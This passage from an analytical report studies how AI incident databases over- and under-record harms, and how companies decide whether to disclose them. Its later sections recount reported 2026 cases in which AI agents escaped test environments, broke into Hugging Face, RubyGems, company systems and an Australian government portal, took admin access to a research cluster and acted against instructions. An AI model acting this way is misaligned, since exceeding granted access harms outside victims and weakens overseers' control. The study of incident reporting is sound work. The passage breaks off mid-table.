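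*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) breaks down changes in the AIID by subject, using the tracker's labels. Reports of discrimination and of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, while reports of incidents involving human-computer interaction, which include delusions linked to chatbots, rose. Reports of malicious actors have grown eightfold since 2022, the largest increase of any domain. Allaham and colleagues had found little coverage of human-computer interaction in articles up to October 2024, so journalists seem to have taken up the subject within about a year.

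### Workers and children

*Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) shows how the same selection works on one group of victims, workers. Ledford searched both databases on 1 August 2024 for harm to workers, with a focus on the United States. AIM had 600 entries since January 2023 that listed workers as affected, with 6,744 news reports between them. The software had marked 35% of them as a "future threat", compared with 25% in AIM as a whole. The figure was 70% in arts, entertainment and recreation. Much of AIM's material on labour is therefore worry about what AI will do to jobs, and a large part of it concerns performers and artists.

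Ledford warns that relying on news may overrepresent entertainment, and mentions the Hollywood strikes, which drew heavy coverage regardless of how exposed other industries were. Actors and screenwriters are well known, organised and used to talking to reporters, while a warehouse worker whose shifts an algorithm sets is much less likely to get a journalist's attention. Entertainment is also prominent in the AIAAIC repository. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted its 905 incidents in May 2024 and found 193 (21%) in media, entertainment, sports and the arts, and 40 in banking. Health care was not among the seven largest sectors, so it had at most 35.

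Ledford found labour harm hard to locate in the AIID. Seven search terms, including "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death", returned about 126 of the 721 incidents. Ledford read these and judged that 57, or 8% of the database, directly concerned AI's effects on workers. The reporting often left labour in the background. When Amazon's recruiting software downgraded female applicants, for example, some articles focused on the sexism in its training data. An editor who relies on such articles may record discrimination and miss the employment harm.

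Harms to children, by contrast, attract coverage because readers care about child victims. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving minors, with 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. They removed duplicates, so the AIID may hold more than 47 child cases. They coded each incident by hand for one main harm to the child and one main cause.

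The harms cluster in how AI depicts children, their dignity and their psychological state. The causes are more often misuse, poor governance or an unsuitable setting than a defect in the model. Jiao and colleagues conclude that model testing alone cannot anticipate the harms to children that the public record documents most often. But reporters can spot a classmate misusing a "nudify" app much more easily than a flaw in a model, and Jiao and colleagues list reporting bias and missing technical detail among the threats to their results. Coders also agreed only moderately on causes, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67. Alpha allows for chance agreement, and researchers usually want 0.80 for firm conclusions. The coders often disagreed about whether a case was malicious or merely improper use, which is part of the boundary between misuse and accident.

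One of the three cases Jiao and colleagues examine shows how a routine technical error becomes news. In 2025, a weapons-detection system at a school near Baltimore mistook a pupil's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. When a guard checks and dismisses a false alarm, the software has failed in the same way, but nobody outside the school is likely to hear of it.

### Language and country

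The AIID's reports come almost exclusively from English-language media, according to Richards and colleagues. Agarwal and Nene list the eight outlets that had supplied the most reports by May 2024, led by the *Guardian* (143), *The Verge* (95) and the *New York Times* (94). All eight publish in English, and together they account for 632 reports, nearly 18% of the 3,545 that Ledford found in the database three months later. Contributors with translation tools still have to think of looking for coverage in other languages.

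Country counts show a similar tilt. The United States accounted for 424 of AIAAIC's 905 incidents, or 47%, while the United Kingdom had 59, China 53 and India 21. By comparison, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans make up about 18% of ChatGPT's users. The gap is only a rough measure of bias, since AIAAIC also covers self-driving cars and police face recognition, which Americans may have encountered earlier and more often than most people. Still, it is hard to believe that India, with more than a billion people, had only one twentieth as many AI harms as the United States.

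How selective coverage distorts the balance among the three categories depends on what happens in the places that nobody searches. The only direct test so far was unplanned. Atherton's search of the Kosovo press turned up mostly political influence operations, a form of misuse that the language barrier had hidden. In the United States, robotaxis and lawsuits against chatbot makers give English-language reporters a supply of accidents to cover, so a database that relies heavily on American news may overstate accidents relative to election manipulation elsewhere. However, one country's press is weak evidence for that, and a search of Indian or Brazilian papers might turn up something quite different.

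### Which way salience pushes each kind of harm

Scams and deepfakes with a named victim suit news coverage because they offer a person, a sum of money and a trick that readers can picture. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) describes how researchers at the news site Cybernews analyzed the AIID's 346 incidents for 2025. They found deepfakes in 179 incidents, and in 107 of the 132 fraud cases. One Florida woman lost $15,000 to a caller who used a copy of her daughter's voice, and a British widow lost about £500,000 to someone posing as the actor Jason Momoa.

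It is fair to infer that these cases are overrepresented within misuse. A victim who loses £200 to a phishing email written by a chatbot has no story that would interest the press, and may never learn that a chatbot wrote it. It is much less certain that misuse as a whole is overrepresented. There were surely far more than 107 deepfake frauds worldwide in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues tried to establish whether deepfake scams were becoming more harmful relative to exposure, but had to classify the question as unanswerable, partly because attackers don't disclose what they do and failed attacks go unreported. If there are millions of small AI-assisted frauds, the databases could overrepresent spectacular misuse and still underrepresent misuse in general.

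The data may also overcount misuse. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, and Atherton told him that stories about scams on Facebook name Meta but not the tool that made the fake. A journalist therefore often has only the victim's word that AI was involved. Because the AIID accepts alleged harm, it could record a scammer's own imitation of someone's voice as a voice clone. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

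Dramatic accidents probably get more coverage than errors that are hard to notice. Car crashes are sudden, sometimes fatal and open to investigation, and Richards and colleagues counted 41 Tesla crashes among the AIID's 962 incidents. They also describe a sepsis-prediction algorithm that made significantly more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. That case did reach the AIID, but a patient whose sepsis the software missed looks much like one whose sepsis a doctor missed, and the family may never learn that software was involved. The evidence for this difference in coverage is indirect. It consists of AIAAIC's sector counts (86 automotive incidents against at most 35 in health care) and the analogy with causes of death. Hospitals may have used less AI than car makers did, but both pieces of evidence point the same way and the mechanism is plain.

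The news tends to pass over discrimination and other gradual harms, and the databases provide some evidence of this. Reports of discrimination in the AIID fell in 2025, although the overall total had passed that of 2024 by October. Lenders, employers and police forces probably did not cut back their use of algorithms that year. More likely, deepfakes and chatbots took up the attention of reporters and submitters, though some systems may have become fairer or the tracker's classifier may have mislabelled some reports. Mylius told Booth that harms such as the erosion of rights and privacy are less obvious in any single incident but add up to significant harm overall.

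Journalists can also uncover discrimination by algorithms when they have time to investigate. Allaham and colleagues credit investigative reporters with exposing the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the bias of COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Such investigations take far more work than a story about a viral chatbot reply, so the news covers a few large cases and misses many small ones. Most of this discrimination is unintended, so leaving it out makes accidents look like a smaller share of AI harms than they are.

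Technical misbehaviour by AI agents had few of these attractions while it meant a program deleting files or ignoring an instruction on a server. Only a small fraction of the incidents used to test the OWASP security ranking read like journalism, though many of the others may describe weaknesses that never harmed anyone. The Replit deletion probably became a story because a well-known entrepreneur had lost the data and the agent's account of its own "panic" was easy to quote. An unknown programmer with the same loss would more likely have restored a backup without making the news.

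News attention may have changed after July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AIM's November entries on Professor Baude's notes and the Australian breach could reflect editors looking for stories about agents, or simply people using agents more. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could take one kind of mishap, such as a coding agent deleting files, collect the cases that programmers describe on forums and bug trackers, and compare the proportion that newspapers reported before and after July. If that proportion had risen, some of the growth in recorded autonomous harm would be due to increased coverage.

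## Are harms from consumer products overrepresented?

Chatbots and image generators account for much of the harm recorded in AI incident databases since 2022. One explanation is that hundreds of millions of people use them, so they cause more harm. Another is that their failures are easier to see than those of software inside a bank or a personnel department. Only the second is a bias, because in the formula R = E × h × q, wide use raises exposure (E), while visibility raises only the recording probability (q). Separating the two effects requires comparing incident counts with use.

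### ChatGPT's share of incidents and its share of use

Cybernews researchers found deepfakes in 179 of the AIID's 346 incidents for 2025 and also noted which products the entries named. According to Voice&Data, ChatGPT appeared in 35 incidents, ranging from copyright disputes in German courts to concerns about users' mental health. Grok, Claude and Gemini appeared in 11 each. Most entries named no system.

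ChatGPT has 35 of the four chatbots' 68 mentions, or 51%. Mengesha and colleagues cite estimates that it received 60% to 75% of web traffic to the main generative AI platforms. If its share was 60%, the other three chatbots had 33 mentions and at most 40% of the traffic, so they had at least 1.4 times as many mentions per unit of traffic as ChatGPT. If its share was 75%, they had at least 2.8 times as many.

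Use alone is thus enough to explain why ChatGPT is at the top of the list. The comparison is rough, because 11 mentions is a small number and web traffic leaves out phone apps, Gemini's answers inside Google Search and Grok's inside X. Counting these uses would probably narrow the gap.

Even with better usage figures, dividing a count by exposure gives R / E = h × q, which still mixes how harmful a product is with how visible its harms are. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), discussing an index that compares AI usage with incident counts, warns that public attention brings more reports into the AIID as usage grows, which creates a spurious correlation between usage and incident counts. Grok's 11 mentions may mean that it did more harm per user than ChatGPT, or that reporters watched it more closely.

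### What unnamed systems do to a ranking

Rankings of companies and products can count only the entries that name one. Booth puts the share of incidents since 2023 with an unknown developer at more than a third, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* puts it at almost half of all reported incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. Of the 3,828 incidents involving malicious actors and misuse, 1,706 (45%) had no organisation named as the system's provider or deployer.

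So many incidents name no system that any one product's true share could fall within a very wide range. Suppose 174 of the 346 incidents from 2025, just over half, named no system. ChatGPT's true share could then be anywhere from 10%, if it was involved in none of those 174, to 60%, if it was involved in all of them. Gemini's could be anywhere from 3% to 53%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the count of named systems is not enough to rule out that Gemini was involved more often than ChatGPT.

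The entries that don't name a product can't be ignored, because they are almost certainly not a random sample of the whole. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for months knows which product it is, as does the lawyer who files the complaint, but the victim of a cloned voice on the telephone doesn't know which program made it. Incidents involving chatbots are therefore more likely to name the product than those involving image, voice or video generators. Deepfakes appear in more than half of the 2025 incidents, and without product names, nobody can say how many of them came from consumer products and how many from freely downloadable models that criminals ran themselves.

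Which company has the most incidents depends on whether one counts by developer, deployer or both. In May 2024 Agarwal and Nene listed the AIID's incidents by deployer, the organisation that put the system to use. Tesla came first with 39, followed by Facebook with 36, and OpenAI had 20. OpenAI comes first in MIT's tracker, which counts by developer. Allmendinger and colleagues link an incident to a company that either provided or deployed the system, and they find that Alphabet, Google's parent company, comes first and OpenAI second. The dates and databases also differ, but a company like Alphabet will have many incidents in any count that combines its search engine, video platform and chatbot.

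MIT attributes 14% of incidents to OpenAI and 10% to Meta, counting only incidents whose developer is among the ten most frequently reported. One of those ten is probably "unknown", because if all were companies, the other eight would share 76% with none above Meta's 10%, making them nearly equal. If so, OpenAI's share of the group's incidents with a known developer is more than a quarter.

### Why organisational uses leave fewer traces

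Businesses and governments also use AI on a large scale. National Law Review's *When Artificial Intelligence Discriminates* cites a 2025 World Economic Forum figure that about 88% of companies use some form of AI to screen job candidates. Lenders and insurers use models to decide whom to accept and what to charge. Yet few recorded incidents come from banking, as AIAAIC's sector counts showed.

One reason is that people often don't know AI was involved. *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Eightfold, whose hiring platform serves major employers. Two applicants allege that the company secretly scored candidates from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success, and that employers often discarded low scorers before a human looked at their applications. If the allegations are true, a rejected applicant would have seen only an ordinary rejection.

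Even applicants who knew about the software could not show from that alone that it had harmed them. Suppose a screening tool passes 30% of applicants from one group and 20% of equally qualified applicants from another. It rejects 80 of every 100 people in the second group, but would have rejected only 70 at the first group's rate. Ten of the 80 were rejected because of the bias, and none of the 80 can tell whether they are among the ten. Detecting the harm requires comparing results across many applicants, and usually only the employer and the vendor have those results.

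A chatbot user can send a journalist a screenshot of the conversation, but someone overcharged by an insurer's model has nothing comparable to send.

Contracts also keep some incidents from being reported. An employer that finds a fault in its screening software may have a confidentiality agreement with the vendor, and has good reason not to alert rejected applicants who might sue. If they do sue, a private settlement may bar both sides from discussing the case.

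Company filings fill little of this gap. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risk warnings that companies listed in the United States must give investors. Companies that had only provided the system had already warned of that type of AI risk in 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that had only deployed it. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) themselves. In seven cases a company had given the relevant warning and then dropped it, four times after settling a lawsuit. All of these incidents had already reached a database, so the figures don't show how many others stayed out, but they do show that an organisation using AI seldom makes the first public record of what went wrong.

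### Cases that litigation and audits brought out

The case of the student lender Earnest Operations shows how long the delay can be. In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest had failed to reduce the risk of its AI lending models harming non-white and non-citizen applicants (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) adds that the company had used such models since 2014 and had applied "knockout rules", which reject an applicant outright on a single criterion. The delay was therefore up to 11 years, though the models may not have had the alleged effect from the start, and the settlement does not prove the allegations. The public learned the terms because a state was a party, unlike in a private settlement between a lender and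 one borrower.

The best-known case in hiring involves Workday, which sells personnel software. Derek Mobley, a Black American over 40 with disabilities, sued the company in 2023 after 80 to 100 rejections through its system. He says some came within hours or minutes of his applying, which suggested to him that software had made the decision. Few applicants would have that many rejections from one system to compare. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled in 2026 that Workday must face the class action. Workday denies the claims and argues that its customers make the hiring decisions. Three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminated, so a careful editor can record only an allegation.

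New York City tried to make such harms visible with Local Law 144, which has been enforceable since July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish bias audits and notify candidates who live in the city. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in an audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one compliance problem in a review of 32 companies. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post that cites the audit.

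New York City had received only two complaints about AI hiring tools in two years. The city has more than eight million people and many employers that screen applicants by software, so the low count is much stronger evidence of low awareness than of little harm. According to the comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often did not know that employers were using AI because employers did not always disclose it. However, the problems the auditors found were breaches of disclosure rules, and some of the tools may have treated everyone fairly.

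Governments can be equally opaque. New York State agencies use AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025). If the software misinterprets a call, the prisoner would struggle to discover the mistake, let alone publicise it. In 2023, the comptroller criticised New York City's "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. City & State New York (2026) reported that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools three years later.

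### Which way visibility pushes the balance

Harms to consumers are easier to see, which raises the recorded share of misuse by ordinary criminals and of accidents that affect individual users, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice. It also lowers the recorded share of accidents inside organisations. The victim of a deepfake scam, for example, knows that the money is gone and often still has the video or messages. Misuse inside organisations, such as an employee faking expense receipts with an image generator, is also hard to see. But a company that catches the employee knows that somebody did something wrong, whereas a biased model can run for years without anyone noticing.

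This also affects the balance between categories. Suppose that in one year there are 500 cases of misuse against the public, 200 accidents involving consumer products and 800 accidents inside organisations. The database records 4% of the misuse cases and consumer accidents, but only 0.5% of the organisational accidents.

| Kind of event | True events | Recording probability | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
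| Misuse against the public | 500 | 4% | 20 |
| Accidents with consumer products | 200 | 4% | 8 |
| Accidents inside organisations | 800 | 0.5% | 4 |

Misuse makes up a third of the events but 63% of the entries (20 of 32). The database records misuse and accidents at the same rate when they happen in public, but misuse is overrepresented because a larger share of accidents happens out of public view. Among accidents alone, two thirds of the entries involve consumer products, compared with one fifth of the events.

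Autonomous harm is probably also underreported as companies use agents on their own systems. If an agent deletes records there, the company's engineers may be the only people who hear of it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data about their own systems, including which tools an agent could use, while public databases mostly hold high-level information. Telling autonomous harm from an accident requires the missing detail.

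Agents that harm outsiders are easier to see, because the victim has no reason to protect the company that ran them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, Hugging Face raised the alarm. The record may therefore cover agents that break into other people's systems reasonably well, while missing most of those that damage the systems of the company running them. No source gives a count of the hidden cases, so the direction of this bias is much clearer than its size.

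### Could consumer products really cause most of the harm?

Consumer products may account for most recorded incidents because they cause most of the harm. Mengesha and colleagues cite about 850 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2025, up from 300 million that January. At that scale, even a very low failure rate produces many harmful events. Consumer products can also cause harm at a pace few organisations could match. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the turn of 2026, or about 160,000 a day. A database that recorded that episode in a handful of entries would greatly understate consumer harm.

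Many consumer harms are also hard to see. Jiao and colleagues warn that gradual harms to children, such as growing dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion, rarely produce an event to report. The millions of conversations about self-harm that never became news are another example. Consumer harms can therefore be badly undercounted and still overrepresented if organisational harms are undercounted even more.

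The dispute is about how much more likely a consumer harm is to enter a database than an organisational one. Suppose a database has 80 entries about consumer products and 20 about organisational uses. Organisational harms actually outnumber consumer harms only if a consumer harm is more than four times as likely to be recorded. If it is twice as likely, consumer products still cause two thirds of the harmful events. The delays and the near absence of complaints in New York make it easy to believe that consumer harms are more likely to be recorded, but they don't show how much more likely.

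To measure the factor, researchers would need estimates of harm that do not depend on publicity. For consumer products, they could review a random sample of the conversations that companies hold. For organisational uses, they could draw a random sample of systems and check the decisions for everyone affected, as regulators do when they examine a lender's files. They could then scale up both samples to estimate the number of harmful events in each setting, and divide the database's entries for each setting by that number to get its recording probability. They would also have to grade severity, because a count of events treats a lost job offer and an offensive chatbot reply as equal. The organisational sample would be harder to draw, because it requires a list of systems and even New York City lacks a complete list of its own.

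An easier test would change how visible a system is while its use stays about the same. Local Law 144 could have provided one, since it requires employers to tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it. If every employer complied and complaints then rose from one a year to hundreds, most of the earlier silence would have been because candidates didn't know about the software. If complaints stayed rare among candidates who knew about the software and how to complain, the case for a large hidden harm in hiring would be weaker. Such harm would still be possible, because a rejected candidate can't see how the software treated everyone else.

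## Which events stay inside AI companies?

Some AI events happen where no outsider has a reason to look. A developer trains and tests a model, and often uses it for its own work, before selling it. If the model does something it shouldn't at one of these stages, the only evidence may be logs on the developer's servers.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several incidents involving OpenAI's agents. In May and June 2026, agents in training runs communicated with one another and reached the internet, although OpenAI had allowed neither. In July, agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face noticed the break-in, but nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed what happened on the research cluster. The public knows about the cluster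 incident because OpenAI included it in its account of the break-in.

Similar events happen when companies use their own models internally. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed in July. An internal model opened a public pull request on GitHub, although it had been instructed to post results only to the company's Slack. Anyone could have seen the pull request, but an outsider would have taken it for a programmer's ordinary work.

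A developer can also overlook evidence in its own logs. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed its tests. The leaders who handled that incident did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them. In terms of the six filters, OpenAI had detected something but hadn't attributed it correctly. If the agents had stopped there, OpenAI's records would probably show a service failure and a security repair.

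### How the 2026 incidents became public

Several incidents at AI developers came to light between July and September 2026. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, points out in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public learned of them from independent researchers, AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's reporting threshold.

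The table gives the delay from the event, or the earliest event in a group, until it became public. Where only the month is known, the delay is a range.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When it became public | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19–20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI's role |
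| Anthropic's models enter the systems of three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | 91–120 days |
| Google's Gemini enters the systems of three companies | May | Late July | 18 September | The *Wall Street Journal*, then Google | 110–140 days |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian government portal | June | – | September | Australia's prime minister | 63–121 days |
| OpenAI's agents post on a German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before publication | 4 September | Outside researchers | At least some weeks |

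The Hugging Face break-in became public quickly because the victim caught the intruder. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without naming OpenAI. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the alert to the break-in on 20 July. The break-in was already public by then, so OpenAI's prompt announcement is weak evidence of what it would have done if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

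Most victims would be less likely to notice than Hugging Face, which IST calls a unique target because it is an AI company that uses AI to defend itself. Anthropic's victims may be more typical. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not detected the activity.

Anthropic discovered its incidents itself, after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted it to look. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its models could have obtained internet access, and by the next day it had identified all three incidents, which involved six runs. It told the victims and its testing contractor, Irregular, on 27 July and published on 30 July. The earliest event went undiscovered for 85 to 114 days because Anthropic had not looked for it, but it published within six days of the discovery.

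Google, by contrast, knew about its incidents and chose not to publish them. A spokesperson for Irregular, the contractor that ran the tests in which Gemini got into the three companies' systems, told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that it had notified all the relevant labs in late July. Google informed the three companies and federal authorities, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, but confirmed the incidents publicly only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them, seven or eight weeks after it learned of them.

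Google argued that the incidents did not warrant disclosure because they had harmed nobody, and compared them to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security weaknesses and report them to the owner. The comparison is loose because a company that runs a bug bounty invites outsiders to probe its systems, whereas these three had been mistaken for a fictional company's network or had left login details exposed. Google's decision also shows how much power a developer has over the record. An AIID editor would normally have to decide from published sources whether unauthorised access counts as harm, but Google decided this before any source existed.

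Outside researchers exposed the wiki incident. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), a team led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a site for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Someone had deleted the pages, so the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history. The day after their report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. It had kept quiet for weeks by then, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). The posts had been on a public website, but a visitor who didn't know what the agents were would have taken the posts for spam.

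The government disclosed the Australian case. SBS News reported it in September 2026 under the headline *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Anthony Albanese is the country's prime minister.

Evaluators can also publish incidents. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported unsanctioned behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests. IST counts 17 unsanctioned actions, 15 by an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI reported no resulting harm, and IST considers its report the most comprehensive of the summer's disclosures. A private contractor such as Irregular has much less freedom to publish because it depends on the developers for its business.

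Even a voluntary disclosure can be partial. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first statement to say that it had found no other activity at the "level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face intrusion, but acknowledged a small number of cases in which its models had used other people's accounts. This did not rule out less severe events. By September, OpenAI had revealed that in May its agents had also hacked RubyGems, a community-run service for sharing software, as Engadget reports in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. The outside investigation was also limited to events between 7 and 13 July, the only period OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The RubyGems hack and the first unauthorised messages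 between agents fell outside those dates.

### Why a company publishes or stays quiet

A company that discloses an incident can expect scrutiny. After OpenAI's announcement in July, advocacy groups asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation, a House subcommittee requested a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Customers may also lose confidence, and victims may sue.

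A company may also have good reasons to withhold details. Anthropic promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of one incident but held back the others to protect the affected organisations. Criminals could also use a full transcript to learn how to repeat the attack. But a company can still publish the fact and date of an event without giving names or methods.

Staying quiet is risky if the event might come out anyway. A simple model shows how a company might weigh the two. Let c be the cost of disclosing now, k the cost if outsiders reveal the event after the company has kept quiet, and p the probability that they do. Silence then costs p × k on average, so disclosure is cheaper when

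p × k > c, or p > c / k

If exposure would cost a company twice as much as disclosing an incident voluntarily, disclosure is cheaper only when the chance of exposure is above 50%. If exposure would cost five times as much, the threshold falls to 20%.

The probability of exposure depends heavily on who else was involved. It is close to 1 if a victim has noticed an intruder, and close to zero if the event happened on the developer's own servers and no employee talks. A company that thinks only of its costs will therefore keep an internal event to itself even if k is very large, and the model predicts that the public record will consist mostly of events with outside victims. The 2026 cases fit this prediction. All five in the table took place on somebody else's systems, and the purely internal events became public as part of the Hugging Face investigation.

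Companies also have reasons to disclose that this model leaves out. Some employees believe in openness, and a warning helps others defend themselves. OpenAI told the makers of the software involved about the flaws its agents had found, and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Disclosure can also help a company's reputation. Anthropic's post lists how its incidents differed from OpenAI's, and the first difference is that Anthropic found them through its own review. A company that discloses second can present itself as more careful, but Google lost that option by not disclosing before a journalist became involved.

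Laws can strengthen the incentive to report or the incentive to stay silent. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the largest AI models, gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. GovAI recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements that would protect companies that report early and candidly. In the model, such protection lowers c, so companies should report some events that have little chance of exposure, but it can't bring out events that they have failed to find.

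### Misuse reports count what a company catches

Companies are much more forthcoming about misuse by their customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish regular reports on people who tried to use their models for fraud, hacking or propaganda. The wrongdoers in these reports are outsiders, and the company usually closes their accounts. The reports reveal that criminals found the product useful, but they also show the company protecting the public.

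OpenAI, Anthropic and Google count different things, so adding up their figures would give a meaningless total. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. A network is a group of accounts that work together and break OpenAI's rules, whether or not they succeed in harming anyone. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) presents case studies, which can differ greatly in the number of victims. One concerns a criminal who used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) describes, largely country by country, how government-backed hackers and propagandists used Gemini.

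The number of incidents a company can report depends on how hard it looks for them. A case usually begins when the company's monitoring flags an account or somebody sends a tip, and then investigators have to work out who is behind it. Suppose 400 malicious networks use a company's model every year and its investigators catch 10% of them. The company can report 40, or 60 if it hires more investigators and catches 15%. Reported misuse would then rise by half even though actual misuse had not changed, and a competitor with no investigators would report no cases.

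Companies also choose which cases to write up, and they tend to pick those that involve a new technique or a foreign government, which other defenders can learn most from. A thousand people who each write a few scam messages with a chatbot may lose their accounts without appearing in a report. Misuse of open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, is also missing from these reports, since the developer cannot see what people do with their copies. Matias and Zhang make the same point about incidents in general. A fall in the number of cases at OpenAI could mean that criminals had moved to open-weight models.

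These reports make the misuse that companies catch much more visible. They are public, describe named operations, and get newspaper coverage, so AIID contributors and the software behind AIM can find them. None of the three companies had a comparable series on misbehaviour by their own agents before the summer of 2026. In September OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, which would be a first step.

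### What companies tell investors

American securities law may not force companies to disclose these events. Listed companies must warn investors about risks in their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but only about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Companies can be liable for misleading statements.

Two separate studies have compared known AI incidents with these filings. Chincholikar and Chawla traced 307 incidents and found only four (1.3%) that a filing specifically identified. Allmendinger and colleagues, who cite that study, found that companies themselves had reported only 1.7% of 1,901 incidents. Chance alone could explain the difference, because with only four cases, the true rate behind Chincholikar and Chawla's figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.4% and 3.3%. The studies may share some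 incidents, but they used different methods, so their agreement gives each result some support.

Companies warn of types of risk much more often than they report events. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted incidents and warnings into the same 24 risk types, and in half of the 1,901 incidents the company had never disclosed a risk of that type, before or after the event. That share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, so warnings have become far more common, but reports of events have not kept pace. Only 23 incidents, about 1%, led a company to revise an existing warning to mention the incident. Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

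Filings also cover some harms more than others. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures and 58% of fraud and scams, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this to who bears the loss. A company loses money when its product fails, but when a deepfake advertisement runs on Facebook, the person who believes it loses money and American law largely shields the platform.

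These filings can reveal very little about autonomous harm at AI developers. The study excludes private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, and Anthropic is also among the private companies with the most incidents. Alphabet does have to file, but it is so large that three break-ins during a test would hardly matter to an investor. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that size also explains why Amazon had warned of the relevant risk in only 8 of 150 incidents and Apple in only 12 of 72.

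*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* also recorded who disclosed each incident, and it too found that developers and users report too little. Like the other two studies, it covers only events that somebody had already made public.

### Which way secrecy pushes the balance

Companies report misuse regularly but autonomous harm mostly under pressure, so secrecy should lower the recorded share of autonomous harm. Better detection could offset part of this effect. A developer has complete logs of what its own agents do, while criminals work hard to hide, so the developer might detect autonomous harm more reliably than misuse.

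The events of 2026 weaken the objection, because for some months the companies monitored their customers more closely than their own experiments. Developers had built their monitoring mainly to stop customers from misusing released models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic ran the tests without full safeguards because they wanted to measure what the models could do. IST identifies the lack of real-time monitoring as common to all the incidents it analysed. Anthropic says that real-time monitoring of its logs would have helped it find the problem sooner.

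In an invented example, a company's customers commit 1,000 acts of misuse in one year, and its own agents cause 100 cases of autonomous harm. The company detects 20% of the misuse and publishes 30% of what it detects, or 60 cases. It detects 10% of the autonomous harm and publishes 20% of that, or 2 cases.

| | True cases | Detected | Published | Share of published cases |
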